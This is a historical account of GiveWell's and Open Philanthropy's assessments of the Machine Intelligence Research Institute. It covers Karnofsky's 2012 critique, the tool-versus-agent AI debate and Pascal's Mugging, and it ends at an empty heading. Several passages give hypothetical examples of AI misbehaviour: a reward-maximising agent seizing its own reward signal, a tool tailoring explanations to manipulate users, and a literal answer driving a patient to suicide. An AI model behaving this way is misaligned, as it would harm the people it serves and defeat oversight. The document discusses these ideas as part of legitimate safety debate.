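# GiveWell and Open Philanthropy's evaluations of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2012 to 2017

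## The institute, its evaluators and their first contacts, 2000 to 2011

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of very capable artificial intelligence (AI). GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, declined to recommend it to donors in 2012. Four years later GiveWell's offshoot, Open Philanthropy, had eight outside academics and four technical advisers review MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy summarised their overall view of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", but still gave MIRI $500,000. In 2017, after one very favourable review of a newer result, it gave MIRI $3.75 million. By July 2022 its grants to MIRI had passed $14.7 million in total, according to the entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to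 do the most good with their money and time. Open Philanthropy published much of its reasoning about the grants.

### The Singularity Institute

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a name it kept until 2013. "Singularity" meant the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, the stated purpose on its early tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders used "Friendly" to describe an AI whose goals are compatible with human interests. The Atkinses provided the early money, while the ideas came from Yudkowsky, who was then twenty and "mostly self-educated", according to an old copy of Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research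 Institute*. At first he wanted to hasten the arrival of AI far beyond human ability. Over the next three years he came to think that such an AI would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute gradually turned to the question of how to build one safely.

In its first decade the institute published mostly prose and very little technical research. Yudkowsky posted long essays online, including *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The institute launched a programming language, Flare, in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. It had a few links to the academic literature. Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection from Oxford University Press, and the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook cited him in 2009.

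The institute put far more of its effort into finding sympathetic people. From 2006 it ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began at Stanford University. Yudkowsky spent several years writing blog posts on how to reason well, known as the Sequences, and in 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, a discussion site. The institute described LessWrong as a key place for recruitment, and many of its young visiting fellows had found the institute there.

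Individual donors funded the institute. The investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005 to 2006, joined the board of advisers, and remained an important donor until 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans together matched up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010 to 2011. In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's gross receipts of $631,794. Amy Willey, an intern, discovered the theft, and the institute later made her its chief operating officer.

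### GiveWell's method and its limits

GiveWell grew out of an informal group that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater, set up in 2006 to compare charities using data. It recommends a short list of charities and publishes the analysis behind each choice. GiveWell's 2012 blog post *Updated thoughts on our key criteria* lists the three things its staff looked for: evidence that a programme works, cost-effectiveness, and "room for more funding", meaning that extra donations would pay for extra good work. By then experience had changed how they used all three. They had given up hoping that charities would prove their own impact and relied on independent academic studies. Their estimates of good done per dollar had proved highly sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. They often asked about room for more funding first.

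The method suits a charity that hands out malaria nets. Researchers can compare death rates in villages with and without nets, an economist can roughly estimate the cost of each life saved, and the charity can say how many more nets it would buy. A group that hopes to prevent harm from machines that do not yet exist cannot offer a trial or a record of past successes. Cost-effectiveness estimates are also a poor fit, since GiveWell thought it generally impractical, outside global health and nutrition, to connect measurable results with the outcomes that ultimately matter. Only the question of what the group would do with more money still applies. When a reader remarked in July 2010 that Friendly AI was "not amenable" to GiveWell's standard methodology, Karnofsky agreed and said he hoped to expand the kinds of work GiveWell did.

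In September 2011, *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) introduced a new arm of GiveWell that would consider any giving opportunity in any field. It would take about a quarter of the staff's research time and start with at least $1 million pledged by donors. It was meant partly for people who give more than $1 million a year, because they like to fund whole projects and had little to choose from on GiveWell's existing list. Karnofsky knew that his staff would lack expertise in most of the fields they might enter, so he planned to consult widely and recommend nothing "without getting as many relevant opinions as we can" (Karnofsky, 2011, *Why GiveWell Labs?*). He later agreed, in an online discussion, that the Singularity Institute suited GiveWell Labs better than GiveWell's standard process.

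By September 2013 GiveWell Labs was working with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Karnofsky (2013) reported in *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)* that the two organisations were ready to move from brief surveys of many causes to "deep dives" into a few. In August 2014 GiveWell renamed the venture the Open Philanthropy Project. The project recommended grants mainly to Good Ventures, became independent of GiveWell in 2017, and is now called Coefficient Giving.

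### How outsiders judge research

Consulting widely works best when it is clear whose opinion counts. In established sciences, a funder who cannot follow the work can rely on credentials, which outsiders accept as evidence of competence because specialists have already checked the work. A doctorate means that university examiners accepted the holder's research. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to specialists, usually anonymous, who advise on whether it is correct, new and worth publishing. Public funding bodies convene panels of specialists to rank proposals, so a grant from one of them is a sign that specialists judged the proposal favourably.

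The Singularity Institute had few conventional credentials. Its best-known thinker had no degree, it had hardly any peer-reviewed technical papers, and its income came from donors who had not had a scientific panel review it. Weak researchers lack credentials, but good researchers may lack them too if they work on a question that no department teaches. Even in 2016, after the institute had turned to full-time mathematics, Open Philanthropy noted that the institute's work did not always fall within any academic subfield and that few people clearly had the background to evaluate it. The lack of credentials was therefore some evidence against the institute, but weaker evidence than it would have been against a cancer laboratory.

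### The 2010 post and Pascal's Mugging

Karnofsky gave his view of the institute in a short post in June 2010, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), after several people had asked for it. He knew about the institute only from reading LessWrong and talking to its president, Michael Vassar. He thought that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and that it was a pity so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. He planned to attend that year's Summit and was open to changing his mind.

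The discussion went deeper in the comments under the post, where a reader, Paul Crowley, asked whether even the best charity for people now alive could compete with one that slightly reduced existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or never recovers from some catastrophe. Karnofsky accepted the comparison as stated but denied that it was a reason to fund the existing groups. He had not yet heard a proposal that he believed would reduce the risk more than ordinary good works do by making the world richer and better educated. It also bothered him that the arguments sounded equally good regardless of the facts about the people and plans involved.

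He called the trap he feared Pascal's Mugging, a phrase Yudkowsky had coined. A stranger with no evidence promises you an enormous reward if you hand over your wallet, or threatens an enormous harm if you don't. If you decide by expected value, multiplying each outcome's worth by its probability, the stranger can name a stake big enough to make paying look rational, however small a probability you assign.

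Nick Beckstead, who six years later would lead Open Philanthropy's investigation of the institute, answered him with a comparison to voting. A voter in an American swing state has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and few people would call it foolish to vote in an important one. A donor with the same chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point would reduce it by an expected one in a billion, or about seven lives counting only the roughly seven billion people then alive. Beckstead thought it plausible that a lifetime of donations could achieve that much. He admitted that the analogy was imperfect, since millions of others vote and very few work on existential risk.

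Karnofsky replied that small probabilities did not trouble him. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he had no such figure for the institute. Beckstead answered that one can lack an exact estimate and still be sure that a probability is above some minimum, such as one in a million. Karnofsky would not accept any minimum for the institute's chance of success. Mathematics could not settle the disagreement, because he needed to see something about the institute's people or methods that made success credible.

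### What Karnofsky asked for in 2011

In February 2011, Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellows programme, and a few others. According to his notes (Karnofsky 2011), the institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, and some fellows got room and board plus $1,500 a month. Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books. Others were trying to publish papers at an AI conference and in academic journals, partly for prestige. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the literature on subjects such as diet, which would also advertise the group's skill at reasoning.

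Murray and his colleagues had no immediate plans for more money, though they thought that a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. The lack of immediate plans was enough to keep the institute off GiveWell's list, and Karnofsky then considered whether existing donors should keep giving. He granted that an unfriendly AI was a threat to human survival, but he doubted that the group could do anything about it. He admitted that his own intuition counted for little because he knew so little about AI, so he looked to people better placed to judge. He found that the famous ones ignored the institute's arguments, while the ones he knew personally disagreed with them much as he did.

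He asked for two kinds of evidence. One was endorsement by impressive people who backed both the institute's mission and its ability to carry it out; speaking at its conference was not enough. The other was achievement, by which he meant "accomplishing something that many have tried to do but few have succeeded at", such as patents, relevant publications or products that sold. He did not think the mission itself required a patent, but he reasoned that people with rare insight ought to be able to turn some of it into successes that outsiders could recognise, and that trying would test the group against something other than its own intuitions. He suggested speech recognition or translation software as harmless places to start.

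The institute's representatives gave weak answers. For endorsements, they named Thiel and Tallinn, both donors, and a friend of the community whom Google had hired. On achievements, they said the group had often changed direction, and that Flare, for example, might have impressed people if Yudkowsky had not decided it was the wrong problem. They were working on publications and affiliations, but were wary of marketable inventions because generally useful knowledge about building AI might help someone to build a dangerous one first. That worry is coherent, but a group can also use it to avoid the test Karnofsky had in mind, and he told them he was sceptical. Like Karnofsky, they did not want anyone to defend the institute with Pascal's Mugging.

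It is unclear how far Murray spoke for the institute. A supporter later complained that none of its leaders had seen the notes before publication. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had arranged the meeting and that Vassar and Willey had both sent corrections. A later spokesman still called Murray's answers unrepresentative, but the institute was slow to give better ones. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote under his 2010 post that its representatives now implied they could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining how.

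### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn was the endorser Karnofsky had not known about. The two spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011, joined by Dario Amodei, later one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, and then wrote to each other until 24 June (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky told Tallinn that he was struggling to find a way to evaluate the team and saw few technical credentials. Tallinn answered that he had programmed computers for most of his life and could vouch that they were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. But he also said that he knew little of their research output, and that their main contribution was to have pointed out the problem at all. He therefore vouched for the team's intelligence and choice of subject, but not for the quality of its research.

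Most of the correspondence concerned what an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can, would look like. Karnofsky pictured something like Google Maps. The user would state a goal, and the program would predict the result of each possible action, score the results against the goal and display the best plan. It would never carry out the plan, just as Google Maps does not drive the car. He argued that if AGI arrived in that form, the danger would come from malicious users, and the institute's theory of how to give a self-modifying machine safe goals would be irrelevant.

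Tallinn thought the prediction step contained the whole problem. He argued that a predictor good enough to plan anything would already be a general intelligence, and that a few extra lines of code could repeatedly ask it for the best action and carry out each answer. Its developers, racing against rivals, would be tempted to have it improve its own code. Karnofsky replied that a sensible owner would ask it directly for medicines or weapons and would not let it act on its own. Near the end, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as requiring that the first AGI be of this type, have no side effects and never be used to build another type. He put the chance of all three below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent. Karnofsky said this was close to his view but not quite it. He thought it more likely that narrower AI tools would overtake the institute's work before any AGI existed, or that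 the entire framework was mistaken. In his view, it was the usefulness of the institute's work that depended on a long chain of doubtful assumptions.

Each man could count the assumptions in the other's argument, and neither persuaded the other. Karnofsky concluded that they disagreed more about how to handle uncertainty and how people would behave than about computer science. Midway through the exchange, he had said that his mind could be changed either by arguments on the substance or by seeing "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I".

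Karnofsky posted the correspondence in July. In the discussion under *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011), a commenter who was helping the institute at the time wrote that groups working on existential risk would have to publish strategic plans and make their case more clearly if they wanted charity evaluators to rate them. In November the institute appointed Luke Muehlhauser, an intern since April, as its executive director. Six months later, Karnofsky (2012) published his full case for not recommending the institute.

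## GiveWell's critique of May 2012 and the institute's replies

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a post on LessWrong, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He wrote that readers had repeatedly asked about it, and that GiveWell still did not plan to recommend it although GiveWell Labs could now consider it. He had spent more time on the institute than anyone else on the staff. His colleagues agreed with the conclusion but had not all worked through his reasons, so he took sole responsibility for the arguments, while GiveWell stood behind the decision.

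Nine people, including Amodei, Beckstead and Tuna, commented on a draft of the post. Muehlhauser also read a draft and told Karnofsky that he generally found the complaints either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky quoted the remark at the top of the post and counted it heavily in the institute's favour. Yudkowsky replied in June, addressing only tool AI, and Muehlhauser responded to the whole post in July.

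A year earlier Karnofsky had given little weight to his own opinion of the institute's theory. Since then he had talked at length with its supporters, and with sceptics who he thought understood the subject, and had found no clear answer to his objections. He now thought them highly relevant, and no longer accepted it when supporters dismissed them as "layman's misunderstandings". He thought the institute's arguments were too vague to refute cleanly, so he did not claim to have proved its work worthless.

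### A Friendly AI that experts have checked

Karnofsky first restated the institute's case. In the next 20 to 100 years, somebody may build an AGI far more intelligent than people. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and will act to get the highest score it can. People will be too weak to stop it. They value only a tiny part of what is possible, so a utility function written without great care will leave out things that matter to them, and the machine will remake the world without those things. Researchers must therefore develop a theory of Friendliness before anybody builds the machine.

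Karnofsky then imagined that the institute had built the AGI and had a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He put the chance at more than 90 per cent that switching on the machine would cause a catastrophe as bad as if nobody had tried to make it Friendly.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. To illustrate the difficulty, he quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong regular, who had compared the task with cryptography. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove that a scheme is secure and later find a mistake in the proof or a gap in their formal definition of "secure". A proof of Friendliness seemed harder to Dai. Karnofsky thought this comparison understated the danger. The programmers might encode their values perfectly and find that the values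 themselves lead to disaster. Or the values might be fine but the machine's model of the world wrong, in a way that becomes apparent only after the machine has changed its surroundings. In his experience "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", and here the designers would get no trial run.

*Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), by the institute's director, did not dispute the difficulty. Muehlhauser added that the machine's values might shift as it revised its understanding of the world, that the task might be too hard for any human team, and that the idea of a Friendly AI might turn out to be incoherent. But he thought that not trying was worse, since an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain. He thought the objection had force only if somebody could point to a safer route, so its force depended on whether tool AI was one. Karnofsky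 disagreed in the comments. Even if tools were no safer, he wrote, researchers with better technology might find some other approach, and an institute that promoted an especially dangerous one would still be doing harm.

Yudkowsky challenged Karnofsky's number, asking him, "What do you think you know and how do you think you know it?" He argued that human values are complicated but the human brain is finite, so the list of subtle traps must be finite too, and nobody could know in advance that a hundred careful experts would miss one. He also thought Karnofsky had mistaken the purpose of the proofs. In his view, a proof that a machine will keep its goals while it rewrites its own code makes safety possible but doesn't guarantee it, and most of the work lies in choosing the right thing to prove.

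Yudkowsky is right that nothing in the post supports 90 per cent over, say, 50. The cryptographic comparison still gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Cryptographers learn of their errors, and can repair them, because attackers and users try the schemes out, often for years. In the scenario Karnofsky described, the designers would get one attempt.

### Google Maps as a model for AGI

Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of program, the planner modelled on Google Maps that he had described to Tallinn in 2011. He now called such a program a "tool" and a program that carries out its own plans an "agent". A user of Google Maps can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. The program has no reason to trick anyone, because it has no goal to pursue.

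Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent with two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action, A, would maximise some parameter, P, given a fixed set of data, D. A tool then shows the user a summary of the calculation: what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well. An agent instead carries out A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the second step, they can make the program display its results instead of acting on them, and he believed this separation was possible in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, speaking its answers, but it could just as easily have listed its best guesses with their scores.

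*Tools versus agents* (2012), posted on LessWrong that same month, gives the example of a machine asked to prevent human suffering. The machine comes up with two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person reading the list can reject the first plan, whereas an agent acts on whichever plan scores higher.

The institute had discussed a similar-sounding idea called Oracle AI, a machine that only answers questions. Karnofsky thought this differed from his tool, which had no goals. The institute's writers pictured an Oracle as an agent with goals, either locked in a box by its makers or aiming to give helpful answers. Karnofsky complained that the institute's literature assumed an AI would have goals, and cited a well-known paper by Steve Omohundro that defined artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and acts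 to accomplish them.

Karnofsky also addressed objections he had heard in conversation. One was that an AGI would come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He replied that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop, leaving a better tool. Another was that the machine would have to collect data, which is already a way of acting. He replied that it could work from the data it had and recommend further collection to its users, who could gradually relax their supervision as they gained experience.

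Others had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to outrun their rivals. He granted that they might, but doubted that this helped the institute's case. He thought a developer reckless enough to release an untested agent would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of Friendliness, and that the remedy was security that stopped people from launching such machines. Muehlhauser later made the same point about competition, arguing that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. But he wanted a theory of Friendliness to exist for a team to use.

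### Yudkowsky's answer on tool AI

Yudkowsky's main reply was that a tool would need the same specialists as an agent. He compared denying this to saying that someone who optimises sales for an orange company could not do it for a banana company. He described a Friendly AI programmer as someone who can look at the mathematics of a design and see what it would do in the world. His example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent that maximises its reward. A trained reader of the equations can see that such a machine would seize control of its own reward signal, and that it might drop an anvil on its own head because it does not treat itself as part of the world. Builders of a tool would face similar puzzles, such as how the machine locates "the user" inside its own model of the universe.

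Yudkowsky then criticized the program that Karnofsky had sketched for Tallinn, which would score every possible action. Even Google Maps does not examine every possible route, and for hard problems no program can. He gave the Rubik's Cube as an example. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by inventing new methods of calculation, since no unaided brain could do it. A machine that outdid humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, which would make it much less familiar than a route planner.

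The display step also looked harder on closer inspection. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, its users could not check for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. If the machine were instead told to give explanations that people will understand and believe, it would be choosing its words for their effect on the listener.

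Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of how this can go wrong. A patient asks the machine for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and it answers that he will certainly die of it soon. He kills himself in despair, which meets his request by ending the disease at no cost.

This example does not quite apply to the tool Karnofsky described, which scores actions while separate code displays the result in a standard way. The tool never chooses an answer because giving it would make it come true. The DNA example does apply. A person can reject a plan only if he understands what is wrong with it, and the plans that would make an AGI worth having are the ones that nobody could have worked out alone. Karnofsky's answer to deliberate deception was stronger than his answer to plans that involve no deception but that nobody can check.

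Yudkowsky also defended the institute for not having raised the idea of tool AI itself. He argued that many respectable people had proposed an obvious solution to the dangers of AI, and that the solutions all differed. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, wanted to merge people with machines. Russell and Norvig's textbook discussed AI risk for three and a half pages without mentioning tools. He also disputed that software normally waits for approval, since a car adjusts its own fuel mixture and trading programs place orders within microseconds. These examples are stronger evidence against Karnofsky's claim that practically all software usually runs as a tool than against his claim that it can.

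In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make the discussion more formal by sketching how one might build a safe tool from an efficient approximation of AIXI. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own next sensory input, by adding up the predictions of an enormous number of programs. Those programs might represent the world as atoms, paperclips or anything else, so AIXI's makers would have no place to look up what an action would do to people. Karnofsky answered that he could not read the internal workings of Google Maps either, but engineers had built an interface that made it useful. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was not on the level of a human brain. He called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each player picks the comparison that suits him.

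Karnofsky asked for examples of existing software that programmers had needed to prove safe before running it. One reader offered cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code, which showed that the institute's approach has respectable precedents. Another pointed out that cryptographic schemes with thoroughly checked proofs still fail because a real computer differs from the one in the proof. For example, an attacker can sometimes recover a secret key by timing how long the machine takes. This objection brought the discussion back to Wei Dai's worry about proofs.

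By the end they disagreed a little less. Yudkowsky said he did not believe a sufficiently advanced tool was indistinguishable from an agent, and he did not wholly deny that a tool would be somewhat safer, but he thought its mathematics would not be much easier to get right. Karnofsky wrote that they had different intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and that he saw no clear way to settle the disagreement.

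Later events have counted against each position in turn. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), a LessWrong post, presents Karnofsky's forecast that tools would be the default alongside Yudkowsky's objections. It also quotes the independent writer Gwern, who had argued that agents would be more intelligent and more valuable than tools. At the time, one reader thought both camps had been fairly wrong, since the new language models were very general but hardly agents. Another thought development was heading straight for agents.

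As of 2026, AI agents are widely used. Most consist of a language model, which can also answer questions on its own, and a program that carries out the actions the model proposes. Karnofsky was right that developers can separate proposing actions from carrying them out, but Tallinn and Muehlhauser were also right that developers would combine the two.

### Whether the theory would ever matter

Karnofsky's remaining objection was that a theory of Friendliness might prove irrelevant. Computers already outperformed people at some tasks, and the number of such tasks was growing steadily. He thought the theory would matter only if progress jumped suddenly from these narrow programs to an AGI, and he had seen no public argument that it would. As he had told Tallinn, narrower programs might make the theory irrelevant first by transforming the world or people's ability to prepare for AGI.

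Karnofsky also argued that Friendliness might not be a separate problem to solve. As far as he could tell, Watson's programmers measured its intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and the only way to evaluate Apple's assistant Siri was to see whether it helped people. Developers who work this way build in good behaviour along with intelligence. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking meaningless or unimportant.

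Karnofsky had been blunter in 2011, in a conversation with Tallinn that GiveWell published as a transcript. Tallinn said he would like to see research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it began to behave abnormally. Karnofsky told him that some of the institute's work "seems a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

Karnofsky left aside some other objections. AGI might be too far off to worry about, less powerful than the institute supposed, or willing to negotiate with people. On the question of power, humans are far cleverer than mosquitoes but have not managed to wipe them out. Karnofsky found these uncertainties real, but he wrote that if they had been the only ones, he would have thought the case strong enough to invest in. He already took the danger seriously but disagreed with how the institute was addressing it.

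Muehlhauser replied that the institute was not betting on any particular design, but wanted to train experts in "the consequences of mathematical objects for things humans value", who would also judge which research was likely to stay relevant. The case for training them was that machines will eventually do most tasks but will not necessarily do what people want, and that research can improve the odds that they do. This research should start early because difficult mathematics takes time and the market rewards building AI more than making it safe.

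Muehlhauser thought change could be sudden even without a program that rapidly improves itself. If computers became powerful enough before anybody had the right software, the first AGI could be followed by 10 billion copies as quickly as machines could make them.

This is a good answer to the charge that the institute relied on a long chain of unlikely steps, but it works by making the mission much wider, and Karnofsky saw that a wider mission requires a more impressive group. In the comments he distinguished three possible missions for the institute: building a Friendly AI itself, producing a theory of Friendliness for others to use, or reducing the risks from AGI in whatever way seemed best. Outsiders can judge a group with a narrow aim by its results, but when a group asks for money to do whatever seems best, a donor has little to go on except the quality of its people. Karnofsky applied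 the same test to Yudkowsky's claim that the institute would be worth funding even if tools were the right approach.

### The quality of the organisation

GiveWell's usual charities repeat something that has worked before, so Karnofsky could normally avoid judging people. Here he felt he had to, and he warned that some readers might find this mean-spirited. He used only information the institute had made public.

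Karnofsky's first evidence against the institute's general competence was its writing. He had read most of what it had published, including most of the Sequences, and had not found a clear and compelling argument. He thought this mattered because one of the institute's chief aims was to make people aware of AI risk. Muehlhauser agreed that the arguments were often vague. He quoted a blogger who had tried to summarise a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson and had come away with very little, even after filling the gaps with his best guesses. Muehlhauser had started to write clearer papers, but said that the institute lacked the money and people for a full set of replies. Karnofsky accepted in the comments that no group can answer every critic, but he still expected the institute to anticipate the stronger criticisms.

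The endorsements had not improved since 2011. Supporters pointed to Thiel and Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had heard both speak at Singularity Summits and suspected they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in all areas, and Kurzweil seemed to trust transparency and strong institutions to keep AI safe. A clear public statement from either man in support of Friendliness theory would have influenced Karnofsky somewhat. Muehlhauser called the criticism generally true and said that, to his knowledge, the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements.

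Karnofsky also repeated his complaint that the institute avoided tests it might fail, such as making a harmless product that people would buy. Muehlhauser thought commercial work would mostly distract from the mission, and that no group can quickly test a forecast about events 30 years away. He added that the Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford University, worked on the same kind of long-range question and had the outside recognition his own group lacked, with many peer-reviewed publications and some major awards.

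He offered this as a sign that the two groups complemented each other, but it partly supports Karnofsky. Although the Oxford group benefited from its university's name, its record shows that a strange subject did not by itself prevent a group from earning academic credentials.

Karnofsky's sharpest criticism concerned rationality. The institute's staff and supporters often implied that they reasoned better than other people, and they were setting up a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, to teach the skill. Karnofsky had enjoyed Yudkowsky's Sequences and disagreed with little in them, but he did not think they showed that Yudkowsky was unusually rational, any more than good essays about basketball would show that the essayist could play. He wanted to see success that others could recognise, such as businesses, prizes or wealth, and he quoted Yudkowsky's own warning against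 calling anyone rational except the person on top of "a giant heap of utility". He feared that people who believed in their superior judgement would blame their critics' reasoning when they failed to persuade them, and would hire only those who already agreed.

Muehlhauser disputed the use of success as a test of rationality. Citing psychological research, he said that rationality predicts success only weakly, and that inheriting a billion dollars is a more reliable way to succeed. Karnofsky answered that he believed rationality predicted success strongly among people with a comfortable start in life, and Muehlhauser replied that the studies had used privileged Westerners. But Muehlhauser conceded the main charge. He thought that the institute's people were more rational than most, but that they, himself included, had often overestimated how much more, and that its leaders had at many times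 been "pretty irrational about organizational development".

The institute said its purpose was to develop a theory of Friendliness, yet its core staff seemed to spend their time on LessWrong posts, rationality training and, in Yudkowsky's case, popular books. Muehlhauser explained that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had to build a movement before it could get either. One success he cited was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's online novel, which had attracted mathematicians and computer scientists. Karnofsky said that he had enjoyed the novel, the Sequences and the Summit, but that they were not enough.

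Karnofsky's last criticism concerned the 2009 theft of $118,803, equal to 22 per cent of that year's budget of $541,080. He considered this a major failure of hiring or of financial controls, and he had seen no satisfactory public account from the institute. In July Muehlhauser reported that the institute had won court judgments earlier that year ordering both former employees to repay everything, though it had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. It had merged its bank accounts, and at least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked them.

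Someone who had attended the board's discussion of the theft wrote in the comments that the board had expected the news to reduce donations. It had gone public anyway, partly to be honest with donors and partly because embezzlers often move from one charity to the next while each victim keeps quiet. A reader's friend, who was studying accounting, said he would never give to a charity without audited accounts. Muehlhauser answered that he was hiring a bookkeeper so that an audit would be possible, and that donors could earmark gifts to pay for it.

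### What Muehlhauser said had changed

In a long comment under the critique, Muehlhauser compared the institute before and after September 2011, when it hired him as a research fellow. He claimed only that it was "finally reaching a 'basic' level". He wrote that it now had a board-approved strategic plan, a working donor database, monthly progress reports and logs of each employee's work. He expected it to produce more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. The institute had also contracted Rachael Briggs, a philosopher with a strong record in decision theory, to write up Yudkowsky's work in that field for a leading philosophy journal.

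Yudkowsky added that these improvements could not have happened without more money than the institute had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He said that the list of research problems had taken him 16 hours to write, and that most of the other changes had cost very little and came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he became director and called the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. This made him want to say that the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying". He wrote that the barrier had been "a gap in general rationality".

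Yudkowsky explained that he had never meant to blame everything on money. He said he had known he could not run an organisation, the people he had hoped would run the institute had not succeeded either, and the funding had kept the institute running until it found Muehlhauser.

Karnofsky had said that the institute's claim to superior reasoning lacked evidence, and its own director had now supplied evidence against that claim. But the director was also visibly correcting the problems, without defensiveness. Karnofsky had written in the critique that the new leadership was a step forward and that he would not be surprised by some improvement. He still thought it fair to judge the institute by its record, since the new leaders had been in place for only a few months.

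### Small chances and the advice to donors

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its arguments were weak and its staff unimpressive, because so much was at stake. He again called this Pascal's Mugging, and noted that Vassar and Yudkowsky rejected the argument too. Muehlhauser confirmed this. The institute held that the probability of making a large difference was not tiny.

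Muehlhauser, however, relied on the size of the stakes. He quoted Bostrom's calculation that an existential catastrophe would be a loss equivalent to more than 10^16 lives, even if humanity never left the Earth, and Bostrom's conclusion that reducing such risks should be a dominant concern for anyone who cares impartially about humankind. Karnofsky rejected that conclusion in the comments. He also thought it right to compare the institute with every charity that asks for donations, whereas Muehlhauser mostly compared it with other groups working on AI risk.

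Karnofsky's own figures do not amount to a Pascal's mugging. He gave Friendliness theory less than a 10 per cent chance of turning out to matter, and a carefully checked Friendly AI less than a 10 per cent chance of turning out well. He never multiplied the two, but doing so gives an upper limit of 1 per cent, far higher than a swing-state voter's 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, though the real chance might be far below that limit. More important for his decision, he thought that if the institute's work had any effect on the risk of extinction, it would probably raise it by encouraging people to build agents, so the large stakes gave him no reason to donate.

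Karnofsky therefore advised donors who cared about existential risk to hold back their money. They could pay it into a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which the donor later recommends grants, and put "existential risk" in the fund's name so that the institute and its potential rivals would know the money was available. He believed this would serve the institute's mission better than a donation, because it would give the institute a reason to improve. He did not want the institute to lose all its funding, and thought the case for it having some funding was stronger than the case for it having as much as it did.

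Muehlhauser objected that the sponsoring charity need not follow the donor's wishes, but withdrew the point after looking into the large providers Karnofsky had named. His better argument was that reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it. It already had donors, staff and public attention, and had learned how to run a charity whose cause reminded people of science fiction and apocalyptic religion. Wei Dai asked Karnofsky what achievements would qualify a group for such a broad mission, and how likely a better group was to appear within five or ten years if the institute's donors stopped giving. Muehlhauser said he wanted to hear the answer too. The question matters because withholding money helps a cause only if the current recipient reforms or a better group appears.

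Karnofsky said he would read up to 50,000 words of replies that the institute's director or a majority of its board had formally approved, and might then read more. Muehlhauser approved three pieces, which by his count came to 13,940 words. Karnofsky also said he would reconsider his view if the institute won more impressive endorsements or achieved more. He thought the critique might bring out new arguments that changed his mind, push the institute to improve, or persuade its supporters to give their money elsewhere, and that any of these would be good for the institute's mission.

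### Who was fit to judge

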